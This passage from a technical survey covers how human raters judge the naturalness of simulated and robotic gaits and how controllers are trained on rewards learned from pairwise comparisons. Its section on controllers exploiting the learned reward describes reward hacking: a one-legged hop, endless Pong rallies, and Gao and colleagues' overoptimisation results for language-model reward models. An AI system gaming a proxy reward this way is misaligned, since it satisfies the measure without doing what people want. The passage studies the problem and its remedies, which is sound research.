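Slow motion makes quick faults easier to find but also makes a body look lighter. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds. At half speed it takes 0.9 seconds, as it would if gravity were a quarter as strong, so even a good walker can seem to float. Raters should judge naturalness at normal speed and use slow replays only to look for faults. Video can hide shaking even at normal speed. At 30 frames per second, a limb that shakes 30 times per second is in the same position in every frame and appears still, but the recorded joint angles would show the shaking.

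### Stick figures, bodies and robot shells

Hodgins and colleagues tested whether the drawn body affects what viewers notice. They took a runner from a physics simulation and altered its movement by different amounts. Students watched pairs of four-second clips and said whether the two movements were the same. In half the clips the runner was a stick figure, and in half it was a solid body made of polygons. The measure of sensitivity was

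$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{H}{1-H} - \ln\frac{F}{1-F}\right],$$

where $H$ is the share of different pairs that a viewer correctly called different, and $F$ is the share of identical pairs that the viewer wrongly called different. Guessing gives 0.

| What changed in the run | Largest change | Viewers | Average gain in $s$ with the solid body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist of the torso | 10 times the original | 26 | 0.43 |
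| Swing of the arms | 1.5 times the original | 24 | 0.41 |
| Irregular movement of waist, shoulders and neck | about 9° either way | 26 | 0.74 |

A gain of 0.74 would take a viewer who answers 62% of pairs correctly with the stick figure to about 78%. Hodgins and colleagues suggest that solid body parts have familiar shapes, which make small changes in position and rotation easier to see. They don't conclude that more detail always helps, since details such as a loose sleeve could hide an arm's movement.

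Voas and colleagues also rejected stick figures, arguing that raters can't relate to them. They showed figures with skin in a scene with walls, textured floors and lighting, but did not test whether this changed the ratings. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Reality Check* for the gestures of speaking characters, applying the same movements to seven bodies, from a stick figure to a photorealistic person reconstructed from recordings. The photorealistic body separated recorded from generated movement most clearly, and they recommend it for evaluation. They advise caution about using it in finished products, because unreliable movement can put viewers off more on a realistic body than on a simpler one.

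Details unrelated to movement can also shift the ratings. In a first experiment with 131 participants, Du and colleagues found that a frozen face made a character seem less human than a blurred or masked one, but that an opaque mask distracted viewers, so they chose blurring. A simulated walker with a lifelike head and a fixed stare might lose points however well it walks.

A robot's shell probably changes expectations too, since people may accept stiffness in a metal and plastic body that they would reject in a human one, but these experiments did not test robot shells. For a real robot, the safest choice is to show raters that robot, because its future audience will see the shell as well as the gait. When the aim is still to find faults, a detailed body should reveal more than a stick figure. In either case, both clips in a pair need the same body, or raters may compare how the bodies look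 instead of how they move.

### Raters who feel the gait

People who wear an exoskeleton can judge a gait by how it feels. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) studied people wearing Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. Wearers tried one gait at a time and said whether it was better than the previous one, or that they had no preference. They compared only two gaits at a time because people had difficulty remembering more. Wearers could also suggest a longer or shorter step, and the program recorded the suggestion as preferable to the gait they had just tried. After 20 trials, three wearers ranked three step lengths without knowing which was which, and all three rankings matched the program's predictions.

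*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended this to six settings, including step length, step width, step duration and pelvis tilt. Ten values for each setting would give a million possible gaits, too many for the program to evaluate between trials. For each trial, it therefore evaluated only the gaits the wearer had already tried and those along a new random line through its current best guess.

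Later researchers tuned the pushes of lighter exoskeletons that assist the wearer's hips. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, had people walk for 20 seconds with one setting, five seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other. They kept the trials short so that wearers wouldn't forget the first setting. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, recorded one vote for each setting when a wearer had no preference. This leaves the estimated difference between the settings unchanged but reduces the program's uncertainty about it, so the program usually moves on to a new pair.

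| Study | Wearers | Settings tuned together | Trials or comparisons | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 1 | 20 trials | Blind rankings matched for all three |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | Preferred to all four random gaits by four wearers, to three by one and to one by another |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 12 comparisons | Wearers stayed with their choice against an altered version |
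| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons | Preferred to a random setting 90.7% of the time |

Comparing a tuned setting with a random one is a modest test of the tuning. Liu and colleagues found that wearers chose the tuned setting less often when the random one resembled it. All the wearers in these studies were also healthy, unlike many people who need an exoskeleton.

In the 2020 study, the wearers' preferences conflicted. Tucker and colleagues compared two simple measures of a gait. One gives a higher score for keeping the body's weight above the supporting foot. The other gives a higher score to a more dynamic walk, in which the body moves ahead of that foot and the next step catches it. The dynamic measure predicted every choice of two wearers but only one in eight of a third wearer's choices, all of which the other measure predicted. Tucker and colleagues conclude that probably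 no single measure fits everyone. Averaging the answers of people who disagree this much could produce a gait that none of them likes.

Wearers also don't simply choose what saves energy. *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* reports that nine of ten people preferred a hip exoskeleton to help swing the leg forward, although help in the other direction tended to save more energy. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let eleven people adjust four timings themselves with a remote control. They took about eleven minutes on average and ended with widely different settings. Walking with these settings took 16.6% less energy than walking in the exoskeleton without assistance. But shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to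 the saving, so energy alone can't explain their choices.

What a wearer prefers may also differ from what feels natural. The questionnaire in *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) therefore has seven questions about comfort and four about how wearers perceived the exoskeleton's movements. Neither set covers how the gait looks to an observer. Wearers can feel a badly timed push that no video shows, but they may stop noticing a stiff or uneven step that a bystander can see. If an exoskeleton has to feel comfortable and look natural, its designer needs ratings from both wearers and observers.

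## Training a controller on a reward learned from comparisons

A few hundred comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a controller does in training, but they can be enough to fit a model that predicts how people would answer. The controller then trains by treating the model's predictions as an ordinary reward. Christiano and colleagues applied this method to neural network controllers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Later work on simulated walkers, including Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE, uses the same basic design.

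### The training loop

1. The controller starts with random weights and moves the body in the simulator.
2. The program cuts short clips from this movement and sends pairs of them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, or clicks "tie" or "can't tell". The program stores the answer along with the sensor readings and actions from both clips.
4. The program fits the learned reward, a small neural network, to the answers so far.
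5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the controller on the learned reward, just as it would on a handwritten one.
6. The changed controller produces new movement, and the program returns to step 2.

These steps overlap, since the controller keeps training while the person answers questions. The questions arrive about half as often once training has run twice as long.

The person watches a video, while the network receives the corresponding sensor readings and actions. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units. It takes the readings and action from a single moment and outputs one number. They also removed the rule that ends a trial when the body falls, because that rule would have given the controller information about the task that no person had supplied.

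### Turning answers into a reward

The usual link between the network's numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The program adds up the learned reward $\hat r$ over every moment of clip A to get a total $R_A$, and does the same for clip B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}, \qquad R_A = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A),$$

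where $s_t^A$ stands for the sensor readings at step $t$ of clip A and $a_t^A$ for the action.

Suppose an even walk has a predicted total of 3 and a lopsided one a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the even walk is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

The program measures how badly the predictions fit the answers with the loss

$$L = -\sum \bigl[\,y \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\ln P(B \succ A)\,\bigr],$$

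where the sum covers all the stored pairs, and $y$ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and ½ for a tie. In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the rater chooses the even walk and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the rater chooses the lopsided one. Fitting the network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. An expected answer pushes the two totals apart with a strength of 0.27, and a surprising one pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.73, so the network learns most from answers it got wrong.

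People also make mistakes, even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This changes the prediction in the example from 73% to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 71%. The allowance matters much more when the totals are far apart.

| Difference between totals | Chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring clip | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater doesn't | Loss if the rater doesn't, with the 10% allowance |
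|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

Without the allowance, a single slip on an obvious pair could outweigh many careful answers.

Comparisons between clips determine the differences between their total rewards but not the overall level. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every moment leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But if a fall ends the trial, the constant can change the gait the controller learns. Staying up longer raises the total when every reward is positive and lowers it when every reward is negative, in which case falling at once gives the highest total. Running every trial to its full length, even after a fall, avoids this problem.

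A more serious limitation for judging gaits is that the formula scores each moment separately and then adds up the scores. Imagine a walker whose left and right steps can each be short or long. Short-short and long-long are even gaits, while short-long and long-short are limps. If the reward for a step doesn't depend on the step before it, then

$$R_{\text{short, short}} + R_{\text{long, long}} = R_{\text{short, long}} + R_{\text{long, short}},$$

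because both sides contain the same four steps. Both even gaits therefore cannot score higher than both limps, however consistently raters prefer them. Real sensor readings blur this a little, since each pose includes both legs, but the network still has no direct way to compare one step with the next. A one-legged hop is easier to penalize because the idle leg shows up in the readings at almost every moment. To penalize a limp reliably, the network needs a memory, or inputs that describe the last stride or two. Christiano and colleagues mention a network with memory as an option but did not use one for the robots.

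### Choosing which pairs to show

Some answers improve the reward network more than others, so Christiano and colleagues selected which pairs of clips to show the rater. They trained three copies of the network, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged the copies' outputs to train the controller. The program gathered ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the rater those for which the copies' predictions differed most. If the copies predict a 90%, 50% and 20% chance that the rater will prefer the first clip, either answer will correct at least one of them, whereas an answer will probably change little if all three predict 95%.

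On some tasks, choosing pairs this way gave worse results than choosing them at random. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs in which each clip had close to a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Both methods beat random choice on the four-legged Quadruped, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. In those tests, a program compared the clips using the usual score, so no pair was hard to judge. A person would often struggle to choose when the prediction is near 50%, because the two clips may look equally good.

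Early in training, almost every pair is uninformative, since a random controller mostly makes the body collapse or twitch. Lee and colleagues therefore let the body explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase, the reward is

$$r_{\text{explore}} = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar state among those the body has already been in. Repeating a familiar movement earns little, so the body tries varied ones, and the rater has something to compare.

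Lee and colleagues also reused the controller's past movement for training. Their program stored this movement and recalculated its reward each time the learned reward changed, so that the controller would not train on outdated rewards. This made training more stable and reduced the number of comparisons needed.

### Why the questions must continue

Christiano and colleagues got poor results, including some bizarre behaviour, when they collected all the comparisons before training the controller. In the video game Pong, the controller sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the two sides returned the ball indefinitely.

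The controller's movements change as it trains. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward network then has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has no human feedback. If it overestimates the reward for one of them, training pushes the controller towards that situation.

Early clips of a walker might show mostly falls, and from comparisons of these the network could reasonably learn that a higher torso is better. A controller trained on that reward might then bounce on one leg, which keeps the torso high and which raters have not yet seen. If raters keep comparing new clips, the bounce appears in the next batch, they prefer the alternatives, and the network learns to predict a lower reward for bouncing.

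### What the experiments on simulated bodies found

Christiano and colleagues first tested whether comparisons could replace a known reward. Contractors made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and the resulting controllers scored nearly as well as controllers trained on the true reward, though their results varied more from run to run. Depending on the task, a human comparison was typically between half as useful and just as useful as one computed from the true reward. With 1,400 computed comparisons, the controllers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit to movements that usually lead to good ones.

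This is good evidence that the method works, but not much evidence about natural movement, because the contractors were told to judge progress and height. The backflip is more relevant, since Hopper has no standard score for one. One of the researchers answered about 900 questions in under an hour, and Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI, the controller accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the process. With two 1.5-second clips per question, the rater saw about 45 minutes of movement, or roughly 1% of that experience.

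For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same flip:

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v),$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height, $p$ the power at the joints and $v$ the backward speed. That reward produced a flip too, but OpenAI describes it as much less elegant. The formula pays for spinning fast, high and forcefully, and has no term for the landing or for how the flip looks. The researchers judged the elegance themselves, and they compared only one behaviour, so the saving in time may not hold for others.

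Lee and colleagues later taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons and taught the Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. Under the standard reward, the Walker moved on one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both legs in a way they call more natural and human-like. Each experiment took at most an hour of a person's time. The clips lasted one second, which is long enough to notice an idle leg but probably too short to reveal a mild limp.

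The evidence for this improvement is thin. Lee and colleagues show only one controller of each kind and don't report how many they trained. Another set of 200 answers might produce a worse controller. They were also the raters, so they knew what they hoped to see, and no independent viewers compared the two gaits without knowing which was which. Ten runs of each kind with blind ratings would be much more convincing.

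Most of Lee and colleagues' other experiments can't fill this gap because a program supplied the answers by checking which clip earned more of the standard reward. This lets researchers compare training methods without collecting human ratings. But the program would select a clip of a one-legged hop if it earned more reward, so a high score doesn't show that the gait looks better.

### When the controller exploits the learned reward

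The learned reward is still a proxy, so a controller can raise it without moving in a way people like better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), studied this problem in language models, which researchers train on comparisons in much the same way. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people, both to supply the comparisons for training smaller reward models and to score the final results. They then measured how the large model's score, treated as the true one, changed as training pushed the smaller model's score higher.

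The true score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the trained generator has moved from its starting point. More exactly, $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The formula has its peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, after which further training makes the results worse even though the learned reward keeps rising. With more comparisons, the true score went higher and the gap between the two scores shrank.

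Some of that gap arises because candidates are selected for high scores. Suppose three quarters of the variation in a learned reward reflects real quality and the rest is random error. A candidate that scores one point above average can then be expected to be only 0.75 points better in real quality, because a high score is partly luck. Random error like this slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, which could be larger errors on outputs unlike any in the comparisons.

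With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did hardly better than chance, although 700 were enough for Christiano and colleagues' robots. The robot tasks were much simpler because their true rewards were quadratic functions of the sensor readings. Naturalness is probably harder to learn than those functions, but these experiments can't show how much harder.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence from the starting model, it grows roughly as

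$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

They proved this for a simplified problem of choosing among random candidates and found that it closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The limit on divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, while a looser one makes the controller more likely to exploit errors in the learned reward.

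Extra comparisons bring modest gains under this rule. When data are the limiting factor, going from 700 to 1,400 comparisons raises the possible improvement by about 5%, and going from 200 to 2,000 raises it by about 20%. The gains might be larger for a walker, because the theory assumes that knowing the quality of one candidate doesn't help predict the quality of another. With gaits, an answer about one limp should help the network recognise similar ones.

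Keeping a controller close to its starting point is harder for a walker than for a language model, which is already competent before this kind of training begins. A walker usually starts with random weights, and a controller kept close to those could not walk. A designer could first train a plain but acceptable walk and then limit how far the controller may move from it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, with no measurable gain beyond that. For walkers, it may be simpler to save controllers throughout training and have people compare the later ones with the earlier ones. If the learned reward has gone up but people no longer prefer the newer gait, training has gone too far.

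Further rounds of questions also help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of asking for comparisons, fitting the reward and training the generator four times, again with language models and simulated raters. Exploitation of the reward decreased with each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth. Refitting the reward to the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the generator from its original state each round was more robust than continuing to train it, because a generator that had already learned to exploit the reward often failed to recover.

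Another remedy uses the disagreement between copies of the learned reward. Suppose three copies give a strange new gait 5, 1 and −2 points. The average is 1.3, which may still be high enough for the controller to adopt the gait. A cautious designer can train on the lowest score instead, here −2, so that a gait scores well only if all three copies score it well. This works only if the copies make different mistakes. If no rater saw a certain kind of limp, all three copies may overrate it.

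None of these measures corrects the raters' own mistakes. If raters cannot see a fault, more answers from them would only train the network to match their mistaken judgment more closely.

### Combining a task reward with a learned style

People don't need to judge what a computer can measure. Speed, falls and torque can stay in a handwritten reward while raters consider only whether the movement looks natural. The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

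$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{style}}.$$

The next table applies this to the Walker. The task rewards come from its standard formula, and the style rewards are invented.

| Behaviour | Task reward per step | Style reward per step | Sum, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Sum, $\lambda = 1$ | Sum, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast hop on one leg | 1.00 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| Slower even walk | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 5.83 |
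| Standing still | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 6.17 |

The even walk scores highest when the style weight is between about 0.2 and 6.6. Below that range the hop scores highest, and above it standing still does, because a motionless body has no visible faults. The range is wide, but the designer can't know it in advance, and it may shift whenever the program refits the learned reward.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, avoid this weight by turning the task into a set of limits. Their simulated ANYmal, the four-legged robot that Rudin and colleagues also used, had to move forward at one metre per second, give or take 0.2. It also had to avoid drifting sideways, turning and hitting things with its body or legs. The controller could break each limit in at most 10 of the 128 steps in a trial. A faster gait gets no extra reward, so the learned reward determines the choice among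 gaits that meet the limits. Kadokawa and colleagues argue that limits suit goals that a controller has to meet but not maximise, and that comparisons suit style, which is hard to write down.

A designer can also keep the handwritten reward and use people's answers to correct it. *Residual Reward Models* defines the full reward as

$$\hat r = r_0 + r',$$

where $r_0$ is the handwritten part and $r'$ is a learned correction between −1 and 1. On the Walker and the Quadruped, $r_0$ rewarded little more than an upright torso, yet the combination learned faster than PEBBLE. It also coped better with bad answers. In a task where a robot arm had to press a button, a program gave the wrong answer to 10% of the questions. Training on comparisons alone succeeded 16% of the time, while training with a handwritten part succeeded about 99% of the time. With 15% wrong answers, the figures fell to 2% and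 46%.

Those walking tests used computed answers, but five volunteers gave 400 answers for a task in which the arm opened a window. They saw each clip's score as a rough guide. People rating naturalness should not see such scores, which could lead them to favour the hop that their ratings are meant to remove.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also learns a correction, but for rewards that are too generous. The program compares clips from the newly trained controller with clips from a safe reference controller. Where the handwritten reward agrees with people, a penalty keeps the correction near zero. Where the reward and people disagree, the program favors lowering the rejected clip's score over raising the chosen clip's. In tests outside locomotion, with simulated answers, this needed far fewer comparisons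 than learning a reward from scratch.

The method would suit the Walker well because its upright hop and its brisk, even walk both earn the maximum score. If raters choose the walk, their choice conflicts with the tie, so the program lowers the hop's score. The rest of the reward, including the terms for speed and height, can stay largely as it was.

### Human comparisons on legged bodies since 2025

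*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still describes the use of preference learning for robot locomotion as "relatively unexplored". The recent experiments with real people are small, and few concern naturalness.

*LEMUR*, by Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), deals with raters who want different things. The program learns a separate reward for each rater instead of averaging their answers, then trains a set of controllers that weight the rewards differently. When raters disagree, someone producing a natural gait can therefore see the disagreement as a choice between gaits. The method outperformed existing ones on simulated tasks that included versions of Hopper and the cheetah. But it treats every rater as weighing the same measurable quantities, such as speed, jump height and energy use, so these results don't show how well it would separate two people's ideas of a natural gait.

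Training a controller on human answers can lower its standard score. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed collections of recorded movement to compare controllers trained on human answers with those trained on computed answers.

| Body and recordings | Score with computed answers | Score with human answers |
|---|---|---|
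| Hopper, mixed medium and expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2D, medium, from training | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2D, mixed medium and expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. The drop for Walker2D could mean that people made mistakes, or that they valued something the score leaves out. Since the score mostly measures speed and staying upright, distinguishing the two explanations would require looking at the gaits.

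For four-legged robots, *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) reduces the number of questions a user must answer to as few as four in simulations and user studies. A language model proposes several rewards from a description of the desired behaviour, and the user compares the movements they produce. The average squared error was 0.22, against 0.46 for comparisons alone and 0.82 for the language model alone. With so few answers, the user can only choose among the styles that the language model proposes, so a fault shared by all of them would remain.

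Kadokawa and colleagues tackled the problem that people often can't tell which of two clips is better. When a single controller changes gradually, its clips look much alike, and many questions are wasted. Their program instead trains a new controller from scratch after each round of ten questions and compares its movement with that of earlier controllers. A second network learns which pairs people can tell apart. Its prediction becomes part of the reward,

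$$r = 0.4\,r_{\text{preference}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{distinguishable}},$$

so each new controller has a reason to move in a recognisably different way. The inputs to the learned reward include the timing of each foot's contacts relative to the others. This gives it information about the stride as a whole, which a reward based on a single moment's joint angles would lack.

In the study, five people each answered 105 questions about which of two simulated robots stood more like a third one in a reference video. They considered only the height and tilt of the body, and were instructed to ignore the gait. When the two candidates were almost equally close to the reference, people could not decide in about 60% of cases. Once the difference was large enough, everyone could decide, and every answer was correct.

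The researchers used these results to build a simulated rater, which answered all the questions in the main experiments. With this rater, their method needed hundreds of questions to reach a chosen posture, about a tenth as many as earlier methods. A low crawling gait learned this way also worked on a real ANYmal robot. This shows that a robot can walk with a style learned from comparisons, but that style was not based on any person's idea of a natural gait.

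People took about seven seconds to answer each question, so a round of ten took 70 seconds, while training the next controller took 12 to 13 minutes. Answering 300 questions would therefore take 35 minutes, spread over nearly seven hours. That is too long for one person to reasonably do in one session, so either several people have to take turns or one person has to return every quarter of an hour and apply the same standard each time.

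## Substitutes for live raters: recordings, written comments and AI judges

Few people will return to a computer every quarter of an hour for most of a day to compare gaits. Researchers have tried four ways to use human judgement that don't require anyone to answer questions throughout training. The methods differ mainly in what people contribute and when.

| Substitute | What people contribute | When | Typical failure |
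|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Their own movement | Before training | No guidance for bodies and gaits outside the recordings |
| Reusable critic | Tens of thousands of comparisons | Once, for many projects | Unreliable scores for unfamiliar kinds of movement |
| Written comments | A sentence or two per training run | Between training runs | A rewritten reward that doesn't match the remark |
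| AI judge | A written description of good movement | Before training | No penalty for faults outside the description |

### Following a recording

The most direct approach is to record a person with motion capture and reward the walker for matching the recorded pose at each moment. DeepMimic made this approach well known in 2018. It compared joint angles, joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. It also started training trials at random points in the clip, so a simulated body could practise landing a flip before it had learned to take off.

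Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple reward of this kind for a two-legged robot with twelve joints and no upper body. Their target is a hand-written curve for each hip and knee, but the same formula would work with a recorded one. Each joint earns

$$0.15\left(e^{-4\delta^2} + e^{-20\delta^2}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in radians between the joint's angle and its target. A perfect match earns 0.30 points, an error of 6 degrees about 0.26, and an error of 29 degrees about 0.05. The first term falls off slowly, so a leg that is far from its target still gains by moving closer. The second falls off quickly and rewards precision.

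If a simulated walker is scored on how closely it matches a recorded walk, a one-legged hop would lose points at almost every step because the trailing leg is in the wrong place. Flailing arms would also lose points if the recording includes the arms.

But a clip also ties the walker to its timing. If the walker takes a quick extra step to recover from a push, its movements no longer line up with the recording and it loses points, even though a viewer would find the recovery natural. To walk at other speeds or turn corners, the walker needs more clips and a way to choose between them.

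### Rewarding movement that resembles recordings

Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a method from 2021, drops the requirement to match a particular clip at a particular moment. It trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded movement from the controller's, and rewards the controller for movement that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

In Wu and colleagues' version, the discriminator receives two consecutive states of the body and outputs a number $D$. Training pushes $D$ towards 1 for recorded movement and towards −1 for the controller's movement. The controller's reward is

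$$r_{\text{AMP}} = \alpha \max\left(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(D-1)^2\right), \qquad r = (1-\beta)\,r_{\text{AMP}} + \beta\, r_{\text{task}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the style reward and $\beta$ the share of the task reward. Leaving out $\alpha$, a pair of states earns 1 point if $D$ is 1 and nothing if $D$ is −1. If the controller moved exactly like the recordings, the discriminator could do no better than output 0 for everything, and each pair would earn 0.75. For walking, Wu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.8$, so the style reward adds at most 0.06 points per step. For goose-stepping, whose straight-legged style matters more, it adds up to 0.18.

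The discriminator keeps training along with the controller, so if the controller finds a strange movement that scores well, that movement becomes an example of what the discriminator should reject. A reward learned from human comparisons gets this kind of correction only while people keep providing comparisons.

But two consecutive states are only a fiftieth of a second apart, so the discriminator can't compare one step with the next. If the recordings include both long and short steps, a limp that alternates between them could pass, because each moment resembles something a person did. A reward that adds up scores for single moments has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues used a separate symmetry term for every gait except jumping.

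With this method, a recording can replace many hand-written reward terms, as Escontrela and colleagues argued in 2022 after training a four-legged robot with a few seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd. The designer no longer has to describe foot clearance, posture and smoothness separately, because the dog's movement includes them all. Wu and colleagues say that earlier work on such motion priors reduced joint jitter and made foot placement more consistent.

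Wu and colleagues argue that the method suits some gaits better than others. They used it for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running or jumping. They had few recordings of such explosive movement, so the discriminator would penalize the large, fast leg movements it needs. They expect that training a robot to run with a strong prior would produce a smooth, fast walk instead.

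This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it. They report that the selective approach worked better than using the prior for all five gaits, but the training curves they show compare goose-stepping with the prior and jumping without it. A fair test would train the same running task both ways. Their running setup also weighted speed four times as heavily as the walking setup and used half as many simulated robots. It still followed a hand-written leg curve, with the same amplitude as the walking curve and twice the pace. Even if the prior does hinder running, the cause may be the choice of recordings. A discriminator trained mostly on walking is likely to reject a run, and adding recordings of runners might solve the problem.

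Motion capture needs a studio, performers and someone to clean up the data, but no further human time during training. It measures naturalness by closeness to recordings, which are not always good examples. In one comparison, described below, viewers usually preferred generated clips to recorded ones.

### When no recording fits the body

A robot with short thighs and heavy feet can't reproduce a person's joint angles exactly, and nobody can record the movements of a creature made of blocks. Several methods get around these problems.

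For a robot that roughly resembles a person or an animal, the designer can compute the reference motion instead of recording it, by searching for a good walk in a detailed model of the robot. To test training with such references, *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023) collected ratings from 51 people, 39 of whom had never worked with walking robots. Each person watched three videos, one per gait, and rated how natural the movement looked and how well the legs and upper body worked together.

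| Gait | Natural look, 1 to 5 | Coordination, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gait 1, trained with reference trajectories | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Gait 2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Gait 3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The researchers call these figures medians. If the 51 people gave whole-number ratings, the median would be a whole number, so the figures are probably averages. The gap between the best and worst gaits is large either way. Since viewers saw only one video of each gait, the smaller gap between the first two gaits could be due to the particular clips.

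Video is another option, because it exists for far more animals and movements than motion capture does. In *Video2Reward* (2024), a language model writes the reward from a video of the desired movement, and the program then improves that reward using visual feedback on the trained controller. On a task with the four-legged ANYmal, where a score of 1 matches the performance of a reward written by human experts, the result scored 1.003 with the visual feedback and 0.921 without it. These scores don't measure how the gait looks. The researchers themselves judged their humanoid's running pose to be the closest to a real person's.

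A designer can also write the reference by hand, as Wu and colleagues did with their leg curves. This works for any body, but the designer has to know what the gait should look like. For a six-legged creature that exists only in a simulator, people may not know until they see it, so comparisons remain the better choice.

### A critic that many projects can reuse

Human ratings can also be used beyond a single training run. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) presents MotionCritic, a neural network trained on such ratings to score human movement. Other projects can use it without new raters.

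The researchers first collected 60-frame (2.5-second) clips from two programs that generate animated people. Each question showed four clips of the same action, such as walking or throwing, and raters picked the most natural one. They could also answer "all good" or "all bad", but did so in only 2.3% of cases. Ten ordinary adults answered 18,260 questions, which would have taken about 51 hours at ten seconds per question. For each usable answer about one of the two generators' clips, the researchers made three comparisons by pairing the chosen clip with each of the others. They used 46,740 of the resulting 52,563 comparisons for training and the rest for testing.

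The critic was fitted with the same formula that links a learned reward to people's choices. But it processes the whole clip before scoring it, so in principle it can detect that a left step differs from the right step before it.

The table shows how often several measures matched the human raters' choice of clip. Guessing would give 50%. For the last column, a new rater judged clips from the second generator, which the critic had not trained on.

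| Measure | Agreement, familiar generator | Agreement, new generator |
|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Contact between the feet and the ground | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Distance of the joints from a recording of the action | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| Earlier rating model by Voas and colleagues | 49.4% | 52.4% |

For walking clips alone, the critic agreed with people 94% of the time. Combining it with the older measures didn't help, which suggests that it had already learned most of what they capture. Its mistakes were mostly on pairs with similar scores. The two clips' scores differed by an average of 4.8 points when it agreed with the raters and 1.8 when it disagreed. Someone choosing between two gaits could therefore rely on the critic when the score gap is large and ask people when it is small.

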